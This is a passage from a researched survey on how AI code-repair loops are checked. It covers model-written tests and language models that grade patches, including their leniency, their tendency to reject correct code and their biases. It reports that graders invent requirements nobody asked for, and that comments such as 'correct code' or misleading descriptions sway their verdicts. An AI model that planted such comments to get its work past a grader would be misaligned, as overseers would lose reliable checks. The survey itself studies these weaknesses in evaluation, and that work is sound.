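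The model can also write invalid test inputs. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TrickCatcher, a tool that looks for remaining bugs in programs that already pass their tests. When the researchers had a model generate inputs directly from a task's stated constraints, 40.10% were invalid. For example, a task may require a square matrix in which the numbers in each row increase, and the model may supply one that breaks this rule. A correct program can crash on such an input, so the failure is not evidence of a bug.

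TrickCatcher instead has the model write a short program that generates inputs within the constraints, and a higher share of these inputs are valid. This is easier for programming puzzles, which state their constraints, than for a project where nobody has written them down.

### Making the test more independent

Writing the test before the fix stops the model from copying the expected value from the fix, but it does not correct a misreading of the report. Konstantinou and colleagues measured a 25% detection rate, which only partly supports this order because the model in their experiment saw no code, whereas a model repairing a program usually has to read the faulty code first.

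The evidence from actual repair is mixed. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, making the agent write the test before the fix raised the share of valid tests from 72.7% to 82.6%, but the share of correct fixes stayed at about 61%. That share rose to 69.4% only when the loop also tightened the test to reject deliberately wrong fixes. With tightening but without writing the test first, it was 62.4%, so the two steps seem to work best together.

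Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, compared different orders of writing the fix and the test on 120 bugs at Google, none of which had a reproduction test before the developers' fix. Letting the agent choose the order worked best, and it usually wrote the fix first. Some fixes still passed the agent's own test but failed the developers' test.

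Requiring the test to fail on the old code removes tests that never trigger the bug, but not tests with a wrong expected value, such as the one that expects the kettle's rating to be 0. A test can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as calling a function that only the fix adds. Google's system can therefore have a language model read the test log and judge whether the reported bug caused the failure.

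Even a test that fails on the old code and passes with the maintainers' fix may be of little use. In the *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* experiments, a repair agent received 1,104 such tests. The half that was better at rejecting wrong fixes raised the share of correct fixes from 67.3% to 75.8%. With the weaker half, the share was 69.5%.

If a different model writes the tests, it may not share the first model's habits, and it cannot copy from the fix if it does not see it. There is little direct evidence that this remedy works. Konstantinou and colleagues did not test workflows with several models. Lu and colleagues used different models for the tests and the patches, but did not compare those tests with ones from the model that wrote the patch. A vague bug report can mislead both models, and models sometimes fail on the same bugs, as they did on many of the security flaws in PVBench.

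## Language models that grade code by reading it

When a repair loop has no useful test, a language model can read the fix and judge it instead. This requires no expected output or working copy of the program, but error rates vary widely. In published studies, some graders accepted more than three quarters of the wrong answers, and others rejected more than three quarters of the correct programs. The most accurate graders were given a reference fix, the project's tests or the results of real runs.

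### How a grader works

A grader is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt. For the zero fix in the shop, a minimal prompt might be:

```
Requirement: The page crashes if a product has no ratings.
It should load and show "no ratings yet".

def average_rating(product):
    ratings = load_ratings(product)
    if not ratings:
        return 0
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)

Does the code meet the requirement? Answer YES or NO.
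```

The page prints "no ratings yet" only when the function returns `None`. The page's code is in another file, so a grader given only this prompt lacks the information needed to judge the fix.

Other designs give the grader more evidence. In *BuggyMLE* (2026), a benchmark of faulty machine-learning projects, the grader gets three diffs (lists of changed lines) comparing the original, broken and repaired code. It also gets a report of the known defects, but no test results for the repair. The grader in *Dockerless* (2026) can open files in the repository before it scores a patch. The reviewer of the translated parallel programs had each program's output as well as its code.

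A grader can return a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two candidates. Google's system in *Abstain and Validate* (2025) returns a yes-or-no judgment, an explanation and a confidence score. These help people decide which patches to review. The system has no reference fix because it works on bugs that nobody has repaired yet. The paper warns that a grader can go wrong if it relies on a specification written by a model, much as a loop can go wrong when a model writes its tests.

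Teams use graders mainly where running tests is difficult or expensive. To run tests, someone has to install the right versions of a project's dependencies, build the project and isolate it from the rest of the machine. The project may also have no tests. *Aletheia* (2026) notes that self-contained programs with test cases are scarce even in collections of contest problems, and that writing them by hand at scale is impractical.

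### Accepting wrong answers

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models as graders of feedback on code rather than of code fixes. Each model wrote comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, pointing out mistakes and suggesting changes, and then judged the comments of all 14. Human experts labeled about 6,000 comments from six of the models. A comment was invalid if its suggestion was wrong or if it referred to code that the student's program did not contain.

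Most of the graders recognized more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but recognized the fewest valid ones (83.8%).

Only about 7.5% of the labeled comments were invalid, so a lenient grader could still look accurate. A grader that recognized 96% of the valid comments and 25% of the invalid ones would be right 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a program that labeled every comment valid. Discarding the comments the grader rejected would lower the invalid share only from 7.5% to 6.0%.

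Combining the graders helped a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most graders were lenient. Rejecting a comment when at least four graders objected caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

Even a lenient grader can help estimate how much of a model's output is valid, if its error rates are known. Let s be the share of valid items that it accepts, f the share of invalid items that it accepts, and a the share of all items that it accepts. The share of valid items is then

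p = (a − f) / (s − f)

If a grader accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and it accepts 94% of a model's comments overall, then about 90% of that model's comments are valid. An error of one percentage point in the overall acceptance rate changes this estimate by almost five points. Jain and colleagues fitted a similar equation to all 14 graders at once, using human labels for five models. The largest error in the estimated share was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single grader. This method assumes that a grader's error rates are the same whichever model wrote the comments. It also estimates how many items are wrong without identifying which ones, so a repair loop can't use it to accept or reject a particular fix.

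### Rejecting correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) found the opposite tendency. They gave five models more than 700 small Python tasks from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each task came with one correct and one buggy program. The shortest prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. A longer one also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for a corrected version if the model answered no.

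On HumanEval, the models rejected between a quarter and more than half of the correct programs even with the shortest prompt:

| Model | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and repair | Buggy programs accepted, verdict only | With explanation and repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
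| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The longest prompt made every model stricter than the shortest, but it also led to many more rejections of correct programs. On MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation eliminated all 19 of its false acceptances but raised the share of correct programs it rejected from 35.9% (184 programs) under the shortest prompt to 74.1%. Adding the repair request raised it to 87.9% (451 programs). Some of these rejections may be reasonable because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a benchmark's solution may follow only one of several plausible readings of the task.

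They also sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them, the grader claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In another 14% it added a requirement that was not in the task, in 13% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and in 12% it misread the task. A grader that adds requirements might reject the shop's None fix for not logging a warning.

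A model's explanation doesn't always support its verdict. Jin and Chen found 147 contradictions in Gemini's answers, and in 88% of them it accepted code while describing a fault in it. GPT-4o had 61 contradictions, nearly all in the other direction. Newer models also accept code that they have described as faulty. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. A loop that reads only the yes-or-no verdict misses the defects named in the explanation.

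In the same study, three Claude 5.5 models wrote 232 reviews that rejected a patch, and in 27 of them the patch was correct. Eighteen of those 27 reviews described a real defect that the official fix also has. These 18 count as errors when scored against the benchmark, but a maintainer might want to know about the defects.

Rejecting correct code was also more common than missing bugs in *RTLReviewBench* (2026), where 12 models reviewed RTL, the code that describes digital circuits. The models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. The share of correct modules rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across models. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs but rejected 13% of the correct modules.

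### Running the grader's proposed correction

Jin and Chen's remedy is a filter that uses the correction a grader writes when it rejects a program. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original | Correction | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the original |
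| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests, and ask the grader again up to twice |

Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose slightly. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval, for instance, went from zero to 1.8%.

Much of this gain probably comes from the benchmark's tests. Anyone who has those tests can run them on the original program without using a grader. The improvement might be smaller in a loop that has only the extra tests, since a model wrote them and some will be wrong.

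An easier remedy is to change the prompt. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) had models summarize what the task requires, describe what the code does, and then compare the two, without asking for a repair. The share of correct HumanEval programs that GPT-4o recognized as correct rose from 52.4% to 85.4%, although Gemini's share fell slightly on MBPP. The experiment included only correct programs, so a grader that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the results can't show whether the new prompt also makes models accept more incorrect programs.

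In that earlier study, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, compared with 26.2% in the later one. Both studies used the same benchmark and a model of the same name, so small differences in setup can apparently change these rates a lot.

### Why some graders are lenient and others strict

The difference in results is probably due partly to the tasks. In the feedback study, the graders were told that every student program was faulty, so a comment that pointed out a fault was plausible from the start. Jin and Chen's graders had to examine the code itself, and asking a model for a repair encourages it to look for a fault.

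Which grader looks best also depends on the mix of valid and invalid cases. A grader that accepts every item is right on 92.5% of the students' feedback but only half of Jin and Chen's pairs. A developer who chose a prompt for its accuracy on mostly valid items could easily end up with a very lenient grader.

Designers can also choose how strict a grader is. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe the code reviewer that OpenAI offers to developers. They tuned it to raise few false alarms, even if it missed some bugs, because people stop using a tool that wastes their time. They consider a comment worth making if the expected benefit of catching a real bug outweighs the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. When they grade code to train a model, they accept more false alarms to catch as many mistakes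 as possible.

The same model can grade the same patches leniently or strictly, depending on the evidence it gets. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 154 attempts by a GPT-5.4 agent to resolve SWE-bench issues. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, most often because the patch left something out. For example, one Django issue called for an error whenever an option was anything but true or false. The agent's patch checks whether the value is in `(True, False)`, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the patch still accepts 1.

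Such an omission is hard to see in a diff, which shows only what changed. On 32 of the attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the bad ones and rejected almost no good ones when it saw just the patch. Guo and colleagues then gave it an organized summary that included an unverified list of possible omissions. With the summary, it caught 91% of the bad attempts but rejected 86% of the good ones.

Newer models can also be lenient when they grade code fixes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), whose graders include GPT-6 Sol, reports that a grader can be highly accurate on successful patches yet accept many failed ones. It also reports that the rate of these false acceptances depends partly on which agent wrote the patches.

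### Letting the grader explore the repository

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) measured how much a grader gains from reading the rest of the project. Their grader was an agent that could search and open files but not run the project's code or tests. It received the AI-written patch, a reference fix and the text of the tests, and had to decide whether the two patches would give the same test results.

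The researchers also gave the grader a template to fill in:

1. State what each patch changes.
2. For each test, trace the code and predict whether the test passes with each patch.
3. If the predictions differ, name the test and show the code responsible.
4. Conclude that the patches are equivalent or not.

Two patches for a Django bug show why the tracing matters. Both were supposed to print the last two digits of a year before 1000:

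```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # first patch
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # second patch
```

In ordinary Python, both lines print 76 for the year 476. A grader without the template assumed they would do so here and called the patches equivalent. With the template, the grader searched for the definition of `format` and found that the file defines its own function with that name, which expects a date, so the first patch crashes.

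The main test used 200 patches that an agent wrote for SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct. Each percentage is the share of verdicts that were correct.

| What the grader had | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue and both patches, one call | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| The same, plus the changed files in full | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Repository to explore, no template | 84.5% | 87.0% |
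| Repository to explore, with template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Letting Opus explore the repository added only one point over a single call. The rest of its gain came with the template, which roughly doubled the number of steps. On a harder set of 170 pairs of patches, many chosen because they looked alike but had different results, the template raised Opus's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. In about half of the 19 remaining errors, the grader called two patches equivalent when only one passed the tests. It sometimes stopped tracing the code too early, or guessed what a library function did from its name because it could not see the source.

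An accuracy of 93% is less reassuring when most patches are wrong. If the grader misjudged 7% of correct patches and 7% of wrong ones, 7% of the patches it accepted in this sample would be wrong. On hard bugs, where only one patch in ten is correct, 40% of the accepted patches would be wrong.

The grader also relied on a reference fix and tests, which a loop working on a new bug does not have. Ugare and Chandra mainly propose it for training, where these exist and a grader could save having to run the tests. Because it predicts test results, even a perfect version would accept every wrong patch that passes the tests.

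### Giving the grader results from real runs

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a grader judge exploit inputs rather than fixes. Their benchmark asks agents to trigger 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and the browser engines V8 and SpiderMonkey. The grading software runs each submitted input on the vulnerable version, the version with the official patch, and the latest version. The grader reads the output and exit codes of these runs, the exploit's source code and a description of the flaw, then decides whether the exploit triggered that particular flaw.

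Fixed rules are bad at judging exploits. A rule that counts any crash accepts exploits that hit some other bug. A stricter rule, which requires a crash before the official patch and a clean exit after it, rejected 204 of the 464 successful results. One of these was an exploit for a Linux flaw that crashed the vulnerable kernel in the expected way. It also crashed the patched kernel, because the patch had not fixed a related bug, but the latest kernel blocked it. The third run, on the latest kernel, helps the grader recognize such an exploit as valid.

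The grader accepted 455 results, 4 of them wrongly, and rejected 13 that it should have accepted, for a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 97.2%. All 17 errors were on Linux, where the crash reports were harder to attribute than in the browser engines, whose reports named the exact file and line.

Six combinations of agent and model each attempted all 344 tasks, producing 1,600 unsuccessful results. The grader wrongly accepted only 4 of these, a false-positive rate of 0.25%, but many of the failures were probably easy to reject. Kimi K2.5, one of the weaker models, crashed V8 in only 7 of its 103 V8 tasks. The figures may also understate the grader's errors, because the correct labels came from a manual review that also corrected the grader's verdicts, and reviewers who see a verdict may tend to accept it.

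The grader succeeded partly because its question was narrow. It had to match a crash to a known flaw, whereas a grader of fixes has to check for anything that could be wrong. Graders do similarly well on other narrow questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a grader compared reported security problems with evidence about known ones and agreed with two human annotators in 48 of 50 cases.

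High agreement with a human can also be very weak evidence that a grader is reliable. In *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether repairs to outdated tests had weakened them, and it agreed with a human in 375 of 382 cases. But only 7 of those 375 repairs had weakened the test, so a grader that never reported weakening would have agreed with the human at least 96% of the time.

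For actual fixes, Guo and colleagues gave six models the results of the official tests. On 122 new attempts, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the bad ones and rejected 62% of the good ones when it had the unchecked summary, but it judged every attempt correctly when it had the test results. This perfect score is an upper limit rather than a realistic result, because the same tests defined which attempts were good and the model only had to repeat what they showed. Even with the test results, Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 47% of the good attempts, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes wrote that the tests had failed when the evidence it was given showed that they had passed. A loop with a clear test result should therefore act on it directly instead of having a grader interpret it.

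Guo and colleagues also built a version that needs no official tests. It looks for errors introduced by the patch, then has a model write a test that fails on the old code, and uses Llama 3.1 8B to decide the remaining cases. This system caught 76% of the bad attempts but rejected 66% of the good ones, and 19 of its 21 false rejections came from Llama. Of the attempts it accepted for passing the generated test, only 30% were good, though the number of cases was small. Among all attempts that changed any code, about the same share were good, so passing the test was almost no evidence that an attempt was good.

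Trębacz and colleagues report that, in OpenAI's reviewer, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it saw only the changes.

### Choosing the best candidate is not certifying it

A loop can also produce several fixes and have a grader choose one. This is easier because the grader only has to rank the candidates, which it can do well without being able to tell whether the top one is correct. For example, if the only candidates are the zero fix and the kettle fix, either choice is wrong.

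Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, built a grader for this kind of choice. It reads the task and the records of two agents' work, including the output of any commands they ran, and scores both on a scale with 20 levels. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and an ordinary grader returns only the most likely one. Kwok and colleagues use the average instead:

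score = Σ (probability of v) × v, summed over all possible scores v

If the model gives a 60% probability to a score of 5 and 40% to a score of 4, an ordinary grader returns 5, while the probability-weighted average is 4.6. The average separates candidates that would otherwise tie. In one task, two agents had rewritten a slow database query, but only one had compared the new query's results with the original's on the real database. On a five-point scale, the ordinary grader preferred the correct candidate in 12 of 100 runs and tied the two in the other 88. With averages on the 20-level scale, it preferred the correct candidate in 77 runs and the wrong one in 23. Breaking the ordinary grader's ties at random would have given the right order in about 56 runs.

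The full method also averages repeated scores and gives each candidate separate scores for whether it meets the requirements, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors. To save time, it compares each candidate with only a few leading ones.

On SWE-bench Verified, the grader (Gemini 2.5 Flash) chose among three candidate fixes for each task, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. It did not see the benchmark's test results. The three models solved 76.1% of the tasks on average, and choosing a correct fix whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%. The grader's choices solved 78.2%, which achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over that average. They solved only seven more tasks than Opus 4.5 alone, which solved 76.8%.

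The chosen patch failed the tests in 109 of the 500 tasks. In 78 of these, none of the three candidates was correct, so no ranking could have helped. In the other 31, the grader passed over a correct patch.

The grader would need a minimum score to avoid delivering a wrong patch when every candidate is wrong, and for that, scores must be comparable across tasks. Suppose the correct patch scores 18 and a wrong one 16 on one task, while on another the correct patch scores 14 and a wrong one 12. The grader chooses correctly both times, but a minimum low enough to accept both correct patches would also accept the wrong patch that scored 16. If that patch were the only candidate, the loop would deliver it.

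## How a grader's errors change with the code it is given

A grader that accepts 20% of one agent's wrong patches may accept 60% of another's. Its error rates also change with comments, variable names and other features that don't affect what the code does. Comparing two agents with the same grader is therefore risky, and correcting for error rates measured on older code can make the comparison less accurate.

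### Changes that leave the program's behavior intact

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected solutions to beginners' contest problems in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution, and removed all comments. Graders judged each program against the task description, first as it stood and then after each of six changes:

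- a comment claiming that an expert wrote the code
- the comment "correct code"
- a comment claiming that a beginner wrote the code
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the code does
- random 24-letter variable names
- an extra function that the program never calls

None of these changes affects the output, so a reliable grader would give the same verdicts throughout. These are the shares of Python programs that two of the graders accepted:

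| Change | GPT-4o, correct programs | GPT-4o, wrong programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct programs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrong programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 64.2% | 19.3% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 82.8% | 34.7% |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | 63.2% | 18.7% |
| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | 73.0% | 31.0% |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |
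| Beginner author | 79.6% | 29.0% | 53.2% | 13.2% |
| Misleading description | 60.5% | 17.5% | 48.7% | 14.5% |

Most of the changes made a grader either more lenient or stricter toward both correct and wrong programs. Across all graders and languages, misleading descriptions changed accuracy by an average of 15.3 percentage points, the beginner comment by 5.6, random names by 4.3 and an unused function by 3.1. The language made little difference. False descriptions misled GPT-4o more easily than they misled the smaller GPT-4o mini.

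Random names usually made the grader more lenient. In a further test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one-letter names made it slightly stricter, but names of two or more random letters made it more lenient, and longer names had a stronger effect. Larger amounts of unused code also made it more lenient. With eight unused functions in each program, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong programs, up from 37%.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict helped only a little. With this prompt, the "correct code" comment raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but the prompt also made Gemini reject many more correct programs that had no added comment.

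Comments may have so much influence partly because models take shortcuts when they read code. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions about what programs do and found that the models often relied on misleading text instead of working through the code.

In a repair loop, the model that writes the fix usually also writes its comments. A comment such as "handles products without ratings correctly" above the zero fix might sway a grader even if it wasn't written to mislead. But these graders date from 2024 and early 2025, and the programs were short, so the effect may be smaller with current models and real patches.

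### Answer order and the model that wrote the code

Newer graders have some of the same weaknesses. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on choosing the correct program, repair or unit test from a pair. All the models were unstable, and their choices depended on the order of the two answers, variable names and misleading comments.

An earlier version of the benchmark, by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), gives more detail on answer order. It contains 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems. In the repair task, the grader is given the problem, a faulty program, its error message and two attempted repairs, only one of which passes all the tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right repair 84.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 65.9%, while random guessing would score 50%. Swapping the two answers changed some graders' accuracy by up to 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet,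 for example, tended to choose whichever answer came second.

A loop can detect this by asking the grader twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the choice changes, the loop can treat the result as a tie. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) recommends such swaps, along with small changes to the grading prompt. In its experiments, adding a distraction to the prompt reduced a GPT-based grader's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%, although the tests were the same.

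Removing every comment before grading would eliminate misleading comments but also useful explanations. In the 2025 benchmark, removing comments lowered average accuracy at choosing between programs from 70.3% to 69.3%.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 90.5% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in only 72.9% of pairs it had written itself. All 12 graders in that comparison did worse on Gemini's pairs than on Claude's, so Gemini's lower score was not simply due to grading its own code. Part of the gap may come from how the pairs were chosen. Each pair needed one right and one wrong answer from the same model, so it came from a problem that the model solved only some of the time, and the problems in Gemini's pairs may have been harder.

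### Wrong patches from better agents

Jiapeng Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* deals with this difficulty by comparing different agents' patches for the same issue. It uses the patches that 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified produced for 250 issues. All 35 entries used the same simple agent program, mini-SWE-agent, with different models, versions or settings. They solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues.

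Each grader was given the project's name, the issue and the patch, and returned a short explanation, a verdict and a probability. It could not run the code and had no access to other files or the tests. Three graders judged nearly all 8,750 patches. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable before it finished, so the main results exclude it.

| Grader | Median false-positive rate | Range across the 35 agents | Median false-negative rate |
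| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% | 22.2% |

For the median agent, two of the three graders accepted about two thirds of the wrong patches. Each grader's rate varied too much between agents for its median to be used as its error rate on a new agent.

An agent's false-positive rate depends partly on which issues it fails, so Li also compared how often the graders accepted different agents' failed patches for the same issue. The more issues an agent solved overall, the more often the graders accepted its failed patches. The rank correlation between the two averaged 0.819 across the three graders, where 1 would mean that both measures put the agents in the same order and about 0 would mean that they were unrelated. On the same issues, the graders accepted failed patches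 from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half.

The graders also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller than the one for incorrect patches. They were therefore worse at telling correct patches from incorrect ones when a strong agent had written them. The correlation disappeared when Li shuffled the verdicts among agents whose patches were for the same issue and had the same test result.

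A follow-up with eight configurations of OpenHands, a different agent framework, gave an average correlation of 0.944. Li had chosen the method before looking at the new verdicts. The result shows that the pattern isn't limited to one agent framework, but because the follow-up used the same 250 issues, it can't show whether the pattern holds for other bugs.

### Possible explanations

Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes. In the shop example, a weak agent might offer the kettle fix, which looks suspicious because it treats one product as a special case. A stronger agent might offer the zero fix, which looks like an ordinary guard against an empty list.

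Li's data give only mixed support for this. The estimated acceptance of wrong patches was 38 to 48 points lower for issues that all the other agents had solved than for issues that none of them had. If near misses were the cause, one might expect acceptance to be higher for the easier issues, because a failed attempt at one is probably closer to a solution. Li had predicted this too, from an analysis of web-browsing agents. Perhaps a mistake in an easy patch is also easier for the grader to see.

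A grader might also accept a bad patch because the agent's report of what it has done sounds confident, and stronger agents might write more convincing reports. The main experiment hid these reports, so they can't have affected its results, but many grading systems show them. Li tested their effect with 21 agents and 100 issues. Each grader judged every patch three times: without a report, with the agent's own report on that patch, and with a report the same agent had written for another issue.

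Adding the agent's own report changed the acceptance rate of failed patches by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The upper ends of the 95% intervals were +1.0, +1.7 and +3.5 points, so a large average effect is unlikely, at least for a short message added to a patch. Moon and colleagues found a large effect from a two-word claim, but they used older graders and shorter programs, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

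### Could the tests be wrong instead?

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* measures the grader's errors against test results, but SWE-bench's tests reject some correct patches. If strong agents write more such patches, some of the apparent false positives are patches the grader correctly accepted.

To check whether wrong labels could explain this pattern, Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of patches. Li gave it the maintainers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the graders' verdicts. Among 175 failed patches that most of the graders had accepted, its review contradicted the test result for 41 (23%). This happened about equally often for patches from strong and weak agents, which suggests that wrong labels don't explain the pattern. Adjusting for the disputed labels lowered the average false-positive rates by only two to four percentage points.

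This is one model's opinion of other models' verdicts, and the reviewer may miss the same errors they do. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither has labeled any yet. The study has one author, and its code and individual verdicts are not public. GPT-6 Sol, one of the three graders, helped substantially with the design, analysis and writing. The finding that error rates differ between agents is fairly safe because the ranges are so wide, but the exact rates need an independent check.

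### What this does to a comparison

The Youden index, J, measures how well a grader separates correct from wrong patches:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong patches equally often, which is no better than chance. On the successive versions that Li compared, the graders' median J was only 0.19 to 0.38.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain why this index suits comparisons. With s for the true-positive rate, f for the false-positive rate and p for the share of correct patches, as before, a grader accepts a share

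sp + f(1 − p) = f + Jp

of an agent's patches. For two agents with the same s and f, the first term cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, so the measured difference is J times the true difference. With J = 0.4, a true lead of 10 points looks like 4. The lead is too small, but it goes to the right agent.

Choosing a grader by its accuracy can lead to the wrong choice for this job, because accuracy depends on the mix of cases. In an example from Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of the cases were policy violations, a grader with 90% accuracy had J = 0.49 and one with 85% accuracy had J = 0.61.

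If s or f differs between the agents, the comparison may even favor the wrong one. Suppose an older and a newer agent each attempt 100 bugs and fix 60. The grader accepts 90% of the correct patches from both, but the newer agent's incorrect patches look more convincing.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct patches | 60 | 60 |
| Correct patches accepted | 54 (90%) | 54 (90%) |
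| Wrong patches accepted | 20 of 40 (50%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| All patches accepted | 74 | 82 |
| J | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The newer agent appears 8 points better, although the two are equally good. Grading more patches would only measure this false difference more precisely.

A comment can produce a lead of the same size. If 60% of a set of Python programs were correct, GPT-4o would accept 66% of the set when the programs had no comments and 75% when each began with the comment "correct code", based on its rates in the study by Moon and colleagues.

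Li's data include a case close to the example, an upgrade that combined a newer version of the agent program with a higher effort setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of issues solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points when graded by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 points when graded by GPT-6 Sol.

Li examined 20 such pairs of successive versions with three graders. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the grader's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement where the test results were inconclusive. In three, the grader missed an improvement that the tests had established. The verdicts and the tests never showed significant changes in opposite directions. The same graders ranked all 35 agents fairly well, but successive versions were harder to compare because half of the true differences were smaller than five points and the average error was 3.8 points.

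A significant reversal in ranking did occur in a separate experiment on customer-service conversations. On retail tasks, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the reference standard but 17.8 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the grader. Claude often wrote to the customer and used a tool in the same turn, which the company's policy forbade. GPT-6 Sol often cited this when it rejected Claude's conversations, whereas the reference standard checked only whether the database ended up in the right state.

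A low J also makes a grader less useful for filtering a single agent's fixes. Suppose a weak agent gets 30% of its fixes right and a strong one 70%, and the grader accepts 90% of the correct fixes from both. If it also accepts 50% of the weak agent's wrong fixes, the share of fixes that are wrong falls from 70% before grading to 56% among those accepted. If it accepts 75% of the strong agent's wrong fixes, the share falls only from 30% to 26%. The strong agent's user still receives fewer wrong fixes, but almost entirely because the agent writes fewer.

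### Correcting with an older version's error rates

The true success rate p can be estimated from a grader's overall acceptance rate a as p = (a − f) / (s − f), where s and f are the shares of correct and incorrect patches the grader accepts, and the denominator is J. Measuring s and f requires patches with known results. Measuring them once on the old version and reusing them for the new one saves work, but the new version's values may differ.

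In the example, this increases the new agent's false lead from 8 points to 20. The old agent's rates are s = 0.9 and f = 0.5, and the grader accepts 82% of the new agent's patches. The corrected success rate is therefore (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 80%, when the true rate is 60%. The error grows because the formula counts the extra acceptances as successes and then divides by 0.4. Using the new agent's own false-positive rate of 0.7 gives the true rate, (0.82 − 0.7) / 0.2 = 60%.

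Li found the same effect in the 60 comparisons of real versions. Correcting with the old version's rates raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of cases the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, so Li had to replace it with the nearest possible value.

Part of this increase in error came from sampling error, which dividing by a small J also magnifies. In simulations where the grader's error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction still multiplied the average error by about 1.7. In the real data it multiplied the error by 5.2, so differences between the versions probably account for much of the rest. The increase also varied by grader. For Claude Opus 5.5, the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches it had judged before it became unavailable.

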